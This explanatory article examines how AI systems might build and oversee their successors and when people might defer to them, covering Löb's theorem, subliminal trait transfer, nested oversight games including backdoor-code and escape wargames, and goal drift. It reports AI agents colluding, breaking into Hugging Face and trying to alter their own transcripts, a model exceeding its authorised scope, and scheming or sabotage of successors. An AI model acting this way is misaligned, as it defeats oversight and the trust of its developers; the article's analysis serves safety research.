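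The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the program together with attempted proofs. The machine makes a rewrite once the searcher proves that making it now brings more utility than leaving the program as it is, which would let the search for a better one continue. A rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

The machine evaluates each rewrite with its present utility function, so it would not swap a hard goal for an easy one. But the proof covers only what the axioms express. If utility is a reward signal and the machine finds an easy way to trigger it, then a rewrite that exploits this is a provable improvement.

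The machine also has to ignore every useful change that it cannot prove useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time will miss many provable ones too. Schmidhuber was not worried, because he thought people could not do much without a proof either, but engineers adopt changes all the time because they worked in tests. A machine that had to prove in advance that a new training method would improve a language model would probably never change anything.

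In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes a more modest version for programs that can inspect and modify themselves. Each modification must come with a proof, so that chosen properties of the whole system can be guaranteed. A program might have to prove that it will still ask permission before it spends money. Such a property is much easier to state than "has good goals", but guaranteeing it is also less reassuring.

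### Why an agent cannot fully trust its own proofs

An agent cannot prove that a smarter successor is safe by checking its actions one by one. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced the paper *Vingean reflection*, an agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. An agent with a smarter successor therefore has to prove something general, such as "whatever my successor does will be safe". Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers could not predict its moves but had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively toward that goal.

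Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve successors very similar to themselves, which approve similar successors in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. In the most straightforward design, an agent acts only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. This design runs into trouble at the first successor:

1. The agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T.
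2. It cannot list the successor's actions, but it knows that the successor will act only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe.
3. To conclude that these actions really will be safe, it needs the principle "if T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe".
4. The agent accepts only what it can prove in T, so T has to prove this principle about itself.

Löb's theorem, from mathematical logic, rules out the last step. Write □φ for "T proves φ", where φ is any statement. For every T that includes basic arithmetic,

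if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. Let φ be "pressing the red button is safe". If T proved the agent's principle for this action, T would also prove that pressing the button is safe, whatever the button does. The same holds for every other action, so the agent would approve them all.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself: "If T proves this sentence, then φ." Assume that T proves □φ → φ, and suppose that T also proves ψ. Then T proves that it proves ψ, and combining this with ψ gives a proof of φ in T. By the assumption, φ is true. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves that if it proves ψ, then φ. This conditional is what ψ states, so T proves ψ without the supposition, and therefore also proves φ.

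### Ways round the obstacle

An agent can trust a formal system weaker than its own. Suppose T₁ consists of T₀ plus an axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same kind of axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₈. After ten successors the chain reaches T₀ and has to stop. Each successor also has to reason in a weaker system than its predecessor, even though it is supposed to be more capable.

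Alternatively, the agent could approve any successor that keeps the rule "act only on a proof in T" and passes it on, without trying to prove that the successor's actions will be safe. This avoids the problem Löb's theorem creates, but only by giving up the guarantee of safety. It also prevents every later generation from adopting a better logic, so a false axiom in T would last forever.

Making trust too easy causes a different failure, the procrastination paradox. In this scenario, an agent has to press a button at some point but may leave the job to a successor with the same instructions. If each agent can prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, each one leaves the job to the next and no agent ever presses it.

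Using probabilities to assess a successor seems more promising than requiring proofs. An agent that weighs risks does not need to be certain that its successor reasons soundly, and might go ahead if it is 99.9% confident. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not block such agents, but he did not show that they would actually preserve their properties. *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results showing such preservation for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of outcomes weighted by their probabilities. It studies versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it made its observations. This gives two generations less to disagree about if they judge plans from the same starting point.

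None of this limits how often trained neural networks will share their makers' goals, because a neural network does not look for a proof before it acts. The theorem also does not prevent proofs about particular programs, and software engineers routinely produce such proofs. Fallenstein and Soares themselves thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, and MIRI describes the proof-based agents as the best formal model then available of how to reason about a smarter successor.

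The theorem suggests, by analogy, that a model's approval of a successor built with the same methods adds little assurance, because a flaw in those methods could have affected both the successor and the model's judgment of it. For today's systems, the claim to be proved cannot even be stated, because nobody can write down a model's goals as a formula or read them off its weights.

### How one model shapes the next

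A model can influence its successor in four main ways, and each can change the successor's goals without anybody intending it.

| Channel | What the earlier model does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Writes or selects training examples | The successor picks up habits from the examples |
| Reward signals | Scores the successor's attempts | Training strengthens whatever the judge wrongly likes |
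| Code | Writes the training program | A fault changes what the successor learns |
| Tests | Designs and runs evaluations | A successor with the wrong goals passes |

The last channel, test design, determines whether people notice mistakes in the other three. A model that prefers confident answers to correct ones might write overconfident examples, give overconfident attempts high scores and then design a test that rewards confidence. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that a revised improvement process may relax the criteria for accepting further changes, so developers have to re-establish any guarantee they had for the old process.

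A misaligned model could also use these channels on purpose. Chan and colleagues warn that, without enough oversight, such systems could "poison" the development of their successors. A model could favour data, scores and tests that suit its own goals, and a reviewer might mistake each choice for an ordinary research judgment.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question in which an AI designing its successor can either align it with the official specification or align it with the AI's own values while making it appear to follow the specification. Picking the second answer is a bad sign, but picking the first shows little because it is easy to do. In a recent case that did not involve a successor, Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI agents tampered with security tests in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents coordinated on a makeshift message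 board, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to alter their own transcripts, the kind of record that people overseeing automated research would depend on.

### Traits that pass through meaningless data

Data can carry a model's traits even if no person can find them there. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything besides correctly formatted numbers. The researchers then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, by training it a little further on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it names cats more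 often than before.

The filter removed between 23% and 38% of the teacher's answers, and each student then learned from 10,000 lists. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, it appeared for only four animals. Code and written reasoning could also carry traits, and the traits passed on included misaligned behaviour.

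Their explanation depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same weights. In simplified form, let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by JΔ, where J is a matrix of how strongly each output responds to each weight. A small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

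Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the outputs are about, so imitating the teacher's numbers cannot move the student away from the teacher's weights and usually moves it closer. This is guaranteed only for one small step, and only if the student and teacher start from the same weights. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that the overlap lasts over many steps in a small network that reads handwritten digits.

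Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect matters much in practice. They attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. In one test, the untrained model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Students of a teacher that favored wolves named them in 1% of answers with a very small addition, 50.4% with a medium one and about 10% with a very large one. When the researchers trained all the weights, the effect vanished. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The 50.4% rate fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the system prompt that the student had seen in training.

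In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo found subliminal learning even when they trained all the weights. The effect also occurred between different models, though it was much weaker. They compared each student with control students that had learned from a teacher without the preference, and counted how often the student beat every control.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
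|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

So neither LoRA nor a shared starting point is necessary. But the models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers tried many training settings, some of which worked far better than others. Together, the two studies suggest that the channel is real but unreliable, and that it is strongest when a company trains a new version of a model on the old version's output, as normally happens when a model helps to make its successor.

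### Why filtering is not enough

A developer's first defence would be to remove suspicious data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested this with ordinary prose paraphrased by a teacher model that had a preference for a particular animal. When the teacher preferred dolphins, the same preference rose by 19.1 percentage points in student models trained on paraphrases of unrelated text, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. For eagles, the gains were 11.1 and 12.8 points. If text can pass on a trait that its content contradicts, filtering by content will not be enough.

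The paper suggests recording which model produced which data, and testing that model directly. This would help, but a test of the teacher does not fully predict what it will pass on. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that expressed a preference for bears. The teachers acquired the preference about as strongly whether the statement came at the beginning or the end of the documents, but those trained with it at the beginning passed on much less of the preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a teacher's trait can appear in the student as a related one, which developers would miss if they tested the student only for the original trait.

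The mechanism applies to good traits as well as bad ones. A well-aligned model may therefore pass on some of its good habits, but the process is too erratic to rely on for preserving them.

### A trait over ten generations

Most of these experiments stop after one step, but Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran ten steps in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had each produce lists of numbers. At each step, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the previous model's lists. Only the first model in each chain had the word "owl" in its training data.

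The three original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. Their students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation still did in 21.1%. The unmodified model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

A second test is more troubling for anyone who checks successors by their behaviour, because it found that the trait persisted in a model that no longer showed it. When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity was still shifted in the direction typical of the owl-loving teachers. When they took this shift from a tenth-generation student and added it to the unmodified model's internal activity, that model began to mention owls in about 19% of its answers, even without the prompt.

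Two of the three chains came from teachers chosen because most of their output passed the filter, so the rate of decay may not be typical. Each student also started from the same original model, whereas real successors often build on the latest model. Vo and colleagues mention a related study of seven traits, in which repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own text usually left a trait steady or weakened it. In the rare cases where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

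### When each model supervises a stronger one

Developers hope to catch such problems through oversight. People cannot judge a superintelligence directly, but they might use a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and estimates how often it would work.

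They treat each step as a game between a Guard and a stronger opponent, the Houdini, that tries to evade it. Both have Elo ratings, as in chess, and the Guard wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

where E_G and E_H are their ratings in that particular game. They had language models play four games and measured how skill in each game rose with general ability. From this they calculated how often oversight would succeed if the final system were 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

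| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Guards improve, escaping AIs barely do | 9.4% |

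Taking smaller steps makes each one more likely to succeed, but more steps then have to succeed. In one of their examples, the final system is 500 points ahead of the first Guard, and a Guard has a 200-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. Their formulas give these results.

| Number of steps | Guard's chance at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
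| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |
| 5 | 64% | 11% |
| 10 | 70% | 3% |

Two steps work best, but even they usually fail. More steps do not help, because a Guard wins only 76% of the time against an equal, which is the highest success rate any single step can reach.

These figures are less alarming because the experimenters instructed every Houdini to cheat, and a Guard's failure matters only if the system it oversees is misaligned. Suppose that a tenth of new models are misaligned, that the Guard catches 70% of those, and that the developer replaces each one it catches with a sound model. A misaligned model then gets through in 3% of steps, and the chance that none gets through in ten steps is about 74%. If every new model were misaligned, one would get through in 30% of steps, and the chance that none did in ten steps would be about 3%.

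The games are also simple. The hidden flaws only had to pass automatic tests, and people would often have found them obvious. Stronger models were better at producing a flaw that worked, but not at hiding a working flaw from the Guard. Acting out an escape in a story also differs from actually escaping. The rates are best read as showing that the kind of oversight matters a great deal. A developer should prefer methods like debate, where extra intelligence helps the overseer more than the system it oversees.

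### What happens over a chain of successors

Suppose that each new generation keeps the intended goals with probability 0.95. The chance that they survive ten generations is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

For a 95% chance that the intended goals last through ten handovers, each handover would need to preserve them about 99.5% of the time. This is the simplest argument for worrying about long chains of successors, and it assumes that the odds are the same at every handover and that lost goals are never restored.

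The multiplication is correct if 0.95 is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. It does not require the errors to be independent, though people often object that they may not be. Shared causes of error can, however, move this chance away from 0.95 at later steps. In an extreme case, there is a 5% chance that the alignment method fails at once and a 95% chance that it always works. The chance that all ten steps succeed is then 95%, the same as for the first step alone, because success at the first step proves that the method is sound. If developers use one method throughout, the chance that all ten steps succeed could therefore lie anywhere between 60% and 95%.

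The chance that a successor keeps its intended goals could also fall with each generation, because each successor is harder to understand than the last and the process that makes it has changed too. If that chance starts at 95% and falls by one percentage point per generation, the probability that the goals survive all ten generations is only about 37%.

The owl experiment shows that assuming a constant rate of loss can be very misleading. About 56% of the trait survived the first step. At that rate, 0.3% would have been left after ten generations, but 21% remained because later steps each retained more, about 86% at first and about 93% towards the end. An owl preference that nobody is trying to remove or preserve is a poor model for an AGI's goals, but the experiment is some of the only evidence about long chains of generations. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large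 Models* treats as an open question whether alignment persists when language models repeatedly revise the process that improves them.

Goals also change gradually. If each of ten generations shifts them by one unit in a random direction, the typical total shift is about three units, because many of the shifts cancel out. If every shift goes in the same direction, for instance because every generation relies on the same flawed judge, the total is ten. A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor would see a change of one unit each time and might never become concerned. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed safeguard for self-improving models, therefore measures drift from the first model in the sequence.

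Noticing drift makes repair possible, and repair changes the calculation more than any other factor. Suppose that a generation with the intended goals loses them with probability 0.05, as before, and that people or other AI systems restore lost goals at the next step with probability b.

| Chance of repair per generation (b) | Tenth generation has the intended goals | Long-run chance |
|---|---|---|
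| 0 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 91% |

If the chance of repair, b, is constant and above zero, the probability that a given generation has the right goals settles at b/(b + 0.05) instead of falling to zero. But a capable system could do serious damage in a single generation with the wrong goals. b is also unlikely to stay constant, because a misaligned generation that writes the tests for its successor, or hides its goals from the people who examine it, pushes b towards zero when repair is needed. Repair is most likely to work if the developer keeps something the latest model cannot change, such as an older model, tests that people wrote, and original records of how each generation was made.

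## When people should let AI systems take over

Deference means that people choose to let AI systems do the work on successors and make the main decisions about it, because they expect this to go better than supervising work they can't follow. A company can also hand over its decisions without choosing to, if its managers keep approving models that they can no longer check.

In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when AI systems could do them great harm and they rely on the systems not to. They hand over decisions when the systems' choices determine what happens, even if a person approves each one. Kokotajlo compares this second kind to a child king who leaves everything to his vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone trying to predict whether the kingdom will go to war should study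 the vizier.

People can hand over trust to AI systems long before they hand over decisions. In the scenario *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has handed over trust by September 2027, when Agent-4 starts to design its successor. In the ending where people slow down, AI systems make nearly all the important decisions by July 2028. A trustworthy system may also be the wrong one to put in charge. For example, a charity's board might be certain that a candidate for chief executive would never lie or disobey, and still reject her because she takes bigger risks than the board wants.

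One reader objected that this idea of trust is hard to define. A company's employees could ruin it if they all decided to, but few people would say that the shareholders have handed over trust. The reader would rather ask how much oversight remains and how many independent AI systems would have to collude to cause a disaster. Both seem easier to measure, and this approach treats trust as a matter of degree, which Kokotajlo accepts it is.

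### Three forms of deference

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer described three ways to defer to AI systems. The most ambitious is to give one system all the remaining work of creating a safe superintelligence. In a chain of handovers, each system only has to build a more capable successor that deserves the same trust, then pass the task on to it. A developer can also start with an adviser, a system that investigates whether people should trust it with either of these tasks.

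A chain demands less of each system, but a mistake at one step can carry over to every later step. An adviser is useful only if it is honest and the developer knows what its investigation should cover. Otherwise the developer can't tell a thorough investigation from a superficial one. Clymer therefore suggests combining the three.

He thinks deferring to AI systems is safer than continued human oversight if the systems are more capable and more trustworthy than the people they replace. They must be more capable at everything the task requires, including foreseeing dangers and noticing their own mistakes. They are trustworthy if they behave about as safely during the task as they did in tests.

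Comparing the risks of deferring to AI systems with the risks of human oversight can justify a dangerous choice. If human oversight would end in disaster 40% of the time and deference 30% of the time, deference is the safer option. The comparison also counts the faults of human overseers, who leak secrets, overlook warnings and might even sabotage a project.

Companies could test capability fairly directly. They will see in daily use whether their researchers still improve on the agents' suggestions. They could also train a model on data that excludes the AI research of 2024 and 2025, then measure whether it makes the same discoveries faster than people did. This test would be expensive, but unlike short tasks, it would cover research that takes years.

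Trust is harder to establish. Clymer's main argument for trusting a system is that, if it isn't faking its good behaviour in tests, it would be unlikely to change suddenly when the real task began. A group of such systems would also keep checking one another for drift. The checks work only if the systems don't all go wrong together. A persuasive but bad idea could spread through a million copies of one model, whereas a human overseer might have noticed and rejected it.

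Clymer would add other safeguards. AI systems could monitor one another so that several would have to misbehave at almost the same time to escape notice. He points out that Romania's dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu stayed in power for years after most of the country, including much of the army, had turned against him, because it is hard for many people to rebel at once. Developers could also reward systems for reporting misconduct. Or they could first have AI systems do years' worth of research, under human supervision, on whether to defer to AI, until more research would hardly change the answer. Clymer doesn't expect the monitoring to keep working as systems become more capable, and would much rather rely on alignment.

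### Why defer to the weakest system that can do the job

A developer that plans to defer to AI also has to decide how capable the AI should be before it does so. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), which mostly concerns developers in a hurry, Ryan Greenblatt argues for systems only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research and strategy. These systems would build successors, protect against outside dangers such as reckless rivals, and decide when to make AI more capable. People would keep the long-term decisions about values, such as how to govern the world. The systems would have to stay corrigible, accepting correction from an agreed group of people.

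His main reason is the risk of scheming, in which an AI system pretends to be aligned while seeking power for its own ends. He expects more capable systems to be more likely to scheme, and their work is harder for people to check. A weaker system is also easier to contain while people decide whether to trust it, and does less damage if stolen.

Deferring to a weaker system may add little delay, even though it works more slowly. Suppose people need four months to make deference safe, and the work that follows would take them another 20 months. A system that works 20 times as fast as people would finish that work in a month, for a total of five months. One that works 500 times as fast would finish it in little more than a day, for a total of about four months. The weaker system can also spend part of its time working out whether to defer to a stronger one.

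It is less certain that the minimum capability needed for the job is low. If the job requires learning unfamiliar subjects as efficiently as the best human experts, a system that could learn that well might study far more material than any person and soon become vastly superhuman. Greenblatt tentatively thinks the job doesn't require this, because AI systems can make up for less efficient learning with more data.

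A system that isn't scheming may still be unfit to take over. It might give bad advice in good faith about when to train the next model, and nobody would find out until it was too late. Redwood Research therefore also requires good judgment on vague questions that offer little feedback, and a real effort to answer them well even when nobody can check. *The Checklist* likewise says a system needs more than the absence of serious misalignment to be fit for deference, but expects serious misalignment to be the hardest problem to rule out. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Greenblatt suggests judgment and effort might be the bigger obstacles.

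The first system does not have to be perfect if it improves its successors. Greenblatt calls the range of good enough starting points the "Basin of Good Deference". Systems in this basin would notice their faults and correct them in the next generation. Whether goals survive a long chain of successors depends most on the chance of repair at each step, which is high in the basin. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but he doesn't know how hard it is to reach.

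Staying in the basin also takes work that a careless rival can skip. Suppose every month of capability research requires t extra months of safety research, and the company is L months ahead. If its rival does only capability research at the same speed, the company can make

L / t

months of capability progress before the rival catches up. With a three-month lead and t = 0.5, it can make six months of progress. With t = 10, the lead is gone after nine days' worth. AI systems might buy more time by negotiating with the rival or giving it cheaper safety methods. If deference starts well, Greenblatt thinks that the chance of success with a lead of about a month may be above 90%. This is his own judgment rather than a calculation, and it leaves out the difficulty of starting well.

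### Why safety research would have to be automated too

People can't safely defer to AI systems until a great deal of safety research has been done. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues that AI systems will have to do much of it. If they take over capability research while safety research still depends on people, capabilities will advance much faster than safety. For example, if AI made capability research ten times as fast and safety research only twice as fast, one year would bring ten years of progress in capabilities and two in safety. Unless safety turned out to be easy or developers slowed down a lot, people would soon face systems they couldn't control.

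Carlsmith proposes an intermediate goal of building AI systems that safely do alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. This should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who thinks people could build one by themselves should also think they could build these systems. Using such systems is not yet deferring to them, because people can still check the research and make the decisions.

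The best time for such work would be when AI systems can speed up safety research enormously but, given the safeguards around them, can't yet overpower humanity. Carlsmith calls this a "sweet spot" and admits that it may not exist or may be too brief to be useful. As he understands their view, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think AI systems will remain unhelpful or unsafe until people make radical progress on alignment, which would require enhanced human minds. If so, a long pause in AI development would be necessary. Carlsmith thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI help before anyone has seriously tried to use it.

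He himself lists many ways the plan could fail. The AI systems might scheme, and either sabotage the research or hold back their best ideas. Even if they don't scheme, they might cheat on the measure of success, tell researchers what they want to hear, or produce work that nobody knows how to judge. Alignment is a young field, so there are few good examples to train on, and a company might not bother to adapt its models to the task. Even AI systems that are excellent at research could fail if they got too little time or compute, or if human-expert-level research wasn't enough to solve the problem.

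Carlsmith worries most about judging the work, which is much easier for some kinds of research than others. A developer can measure whether a new training method makes a model cheat less often. Explaining why the method works is harder, but researchers can propose explanations and test them, as in other sciences. They can only think and argue about questions like whether an untested plan would keep a superintelligence safe. People have a poor record of settling such questions, as long-running disagreements in philosophy and politics show.

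Carlsmith would automate experimental alignment research first, then use it to find better ways to judge research that is harder to evaluate. Thousands of AI researchers could test, for instance, when a debate between two models leads a judge to the right answer, or how models that behave well on tasks people can check behave on tasks people can't. Companies have commercial reasons to solve part of this problem, because they also want AI to do biology and physics, where results can be hard to judge. But the solutions might arrive only after AI research had accelerated. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building the first good AI alignment researchers won't require a major conceptual advance. If he is wrong, people would need reliable help with the research they are worst at judging.

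### What recent systems have shown

Anthropic tested automated alignment researchers on ten failures and compared them with 28 people on seven of those. The automated researchers mitigated all ten failures. This supports Carlsmith's optimism about experimental work, because it shows that AI systems can make progress on alignment problems when the target is clear.

It provides much less evidence about whether people should defer to AI systems. Somebody had already identified the ten failures, whereas AI systems in charge of successors would have to find failures nobody had listed, including any of their own. Mitigating a failure also doesn't necessarily remove its cause. And a system can be very good at correcting another model's faults but lack the goals people would want in a system they put in charge.

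The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a bad sign for plans in which AI systems police one another. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Clymer's monitoring scheme depends on many agents finding it hard to misbehave together, but more than half of these agents did so. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. That is less sinister than an attempt to seize power, and a hacking test encourages break-ins in a way that ordinary research doesn't. Still, agents that ignore a test's limits to learn how it scores them would be a poor choice to design the tests for their successors.

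OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. It is reassuring that the tests caught this, but staying within authorised limits is about the least people should expect of a system before letting it make decisions, and one of the most capable models of 2026 did not do so reliably.

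People would also need to see why a system acts as it does. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other programs can check that reasoning for signs of deception. OpenAI reports that this monitoring is weaker for GPT-6 Astra. This weakness matters for Clymer's proposal to let AI systems research whether to defer, because the proposal relies on people inspecting records of the research to confirm that it was honest.

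By Clymer's standard, the best current systems may be nearly capable enough for parts of the job, but there is no good case that they are trustworthy enough.

### Convincing work that is wrong

Even if nobody is scheming, AI systems could produce a huge amount of safety research that looks sound on a quick reading but contains errors. People might approve it because they can't study it all, and then build a dangerous successor.

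One defence is to check a random sample. If 5% of 10,000 results contain errors and reviewers examine 100, there is only about a 0.6% chance that the sample contains no errors. But if a single flawed result makes the whole plan unsafe, there is only a 1% chance that the sample includes it. In either case, the reviewers still have to recognise the error. Sampling can therefore show whether the research is generally careful, but not that a particular plan will work.

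Redwood Research would instead build tests for difficult, open-ended work and improve the systems until they did well on them, without training them merely to pass. The last step has to rely on good behaviour carrying over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. That is more plausible if the systems aren't trying to exploit the difference, so the approach assumes that developers have already ruled out scheming.

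A more radical objection is that deference saves no work. To hand over safely, people would have to tell good research from convincing nonsense and make sure that each generation of the systems' successors stayed aligned. These are already the central difficulties of aligning a superintelligence, so anyone who had solved them wouldn't need to defer.

People sometimes delegate problems they can't solve. A government might ask a group of scientists to design a safe reactor without knowing how to design one itself, because it has good reason to think the scientists are competent and honest. Supporters of deference hope to have similar reasons for trusting AI systems of roughly human ability, and these reasons would be easier to get than proof that a superintelligence is safe. But people have much more experience with how scientists' motives hold up under new conditions than with how an AI system's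 do. The difficulties may be smaller with a weaker system, but they remain. How much smaller depends on whether AI systems would repair faults in their successors faster than new faults appeared, and nobody has tested that over a real chain of increasingly capable models.

### Early or late

The case for deferring early rests mainly on competition. Suppose a company is three months ahead of a reckless rival, and making superintelligence safe would take people 25 years. To finish before the rival catches up, the company's AI researchers would have to work 100 times as fast as people. If human checks limit them to ten times human speed, they can do only two and a half years of work in that time. Without the checks, they might finish. With a lead of several years, the company could keep the checks and still have enough time.

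*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. The company makes its models more capable until they could take over AI and safety research if they were aligned. It then stops increasing their capabilities and uses most of its lead to align and test them, saving some for the AI systems to use after the handover. The roadmap recommends this plan only for a company with so little time, and warns that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome.

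The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the project's scenario, in which the United States and China agree to prevent runaway intelligence explosions. They use the extra decade to solve alignment, spread the benefits of AI and keep the process reversible. But one of the scenario's authors writes in the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* that people should mostly be handing over to AI systems by the end of the scenario. For these authors, the dispute is largely about when to defer to AI systems and how much evidence to demand first.

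Companies may hand over to AI systems both too early and too late. *Types of Handoff to AIs* predicts that they will hand over trust too early, by letting AI systems run their own data centres and improve themselves while there is still a serious risk that the systems are misaligned. They may also hand over decisions too late, because they want to keep a human involved in every step. The systems would then be able to take over, while people who understood little of what was happening delayed useful work. The roadmap likewise predicts that most companies will drift into a handover, and favours one that is deliberate and well planned.

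### Whether to choose systems that revise their moral views

A corrigible system leaves moral questions to people. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) instead argues for handing over to AI systems that look for moral truth and change their values when they find good arguments. The pseudonymous blogger, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, thinks these systems could be wiser than people and would be quick enough to make decisions during an intelligence explosion.

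The essay is mainly about how much people might lose by acting on mistaken values. Some philosophers think a larger population is always better if it contains more total happiness. Others think an extra life improves the world only if it is happy enough. A future full of barely happy lives could be close to ideal on the first view and worse than an empty universe on the second. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future guided by a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future, and that an unguided future would have less than a tenth of that. The argument depends mostly on these guesses, and people who don't think value grows with the number of happy minds have little reason to accept them.

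The essay sets strict conditions for handing most decisions over to AI systems. The systems should first show that they aren't scheming, are good at philosophy, and don't want to make their present values permanent. They also need stable preferences, far greater intelligence than people, and a record of good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company.

Handing over moral decisions would deprive people of a say in their own future. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people could keep control of the resources nearest to them and let AI systems decide about distant parts of space. The essay also argues that a future under human control might deny rights to huge numbers of digital minds, but this argument depends on whether such minds would be conscious, which nobody knows. Dividing control seems the more useful reply, but it requires AI systems to keep to the agreement even if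 they later conclude that it is morally wrong.

The main problem with combining the two approaches is that a system that revises its moral views might decide that people should no longer be able to correct it. From outside, a real moral discovery could look exactly like the gradual goal drift that developers are trying to prevent. Philosophers could examine the system's arguments, but they disagree about most of the relevant questions. The same discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* also accepts that making AI systems philosophically competent may be very difficult and may not happen by default. People could still get many of the benefits by asking a reflective system for its arguments and making the decision themselves.

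### Whether trusted systems would slow down

*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that if AI systems take over because people are too slow, progress could slow down within weeks. Systems that cared about people would be alarmed by the pace of development, and might manage to agree on a slower one where people had failed. They could be better negotiators, though this wouldn't help much if a rival refused to stop. Rivals might also trust the systems more if they could inspect how they work, but nobody can yet do this well enough with a neural network. The paper also suggests that progress might instead become wildly faster.

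Trusted systems might return control to people. They could conclude that people had overestimated the danger from rivals, or that they couldn't build a more capable successor safely. A system might also discover that it was misaligned and admit it. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* therefore advises people not to dismantle the institutions they use to make decisions.

Keeping the institutions may not be enough to let people take back control from AI systems. People who only review an AI system's proposals lose practice at making plans and carrying them out. Their reviews can sound competent long after they have lost the ability to do the work, and the loss is hardest to notice when the AI systems do well. To keep that ability, researchers would have to continue doing some difficult projects themselves, even when an AI system could do them better in an hour.

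### Refusing to hand over

People could also refuse any large handover. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo says humanity might do this in an ideal world. Greenblatt commented that if every alternative was worse, it could well be right to trust AI systems despite a serious chance that they were scheming. Kokotajlo agreed that the alternatives might be worse, but urged Greenblatt not to treat trusting untrustworthy AI systems as reasonable just because it will probably happen.

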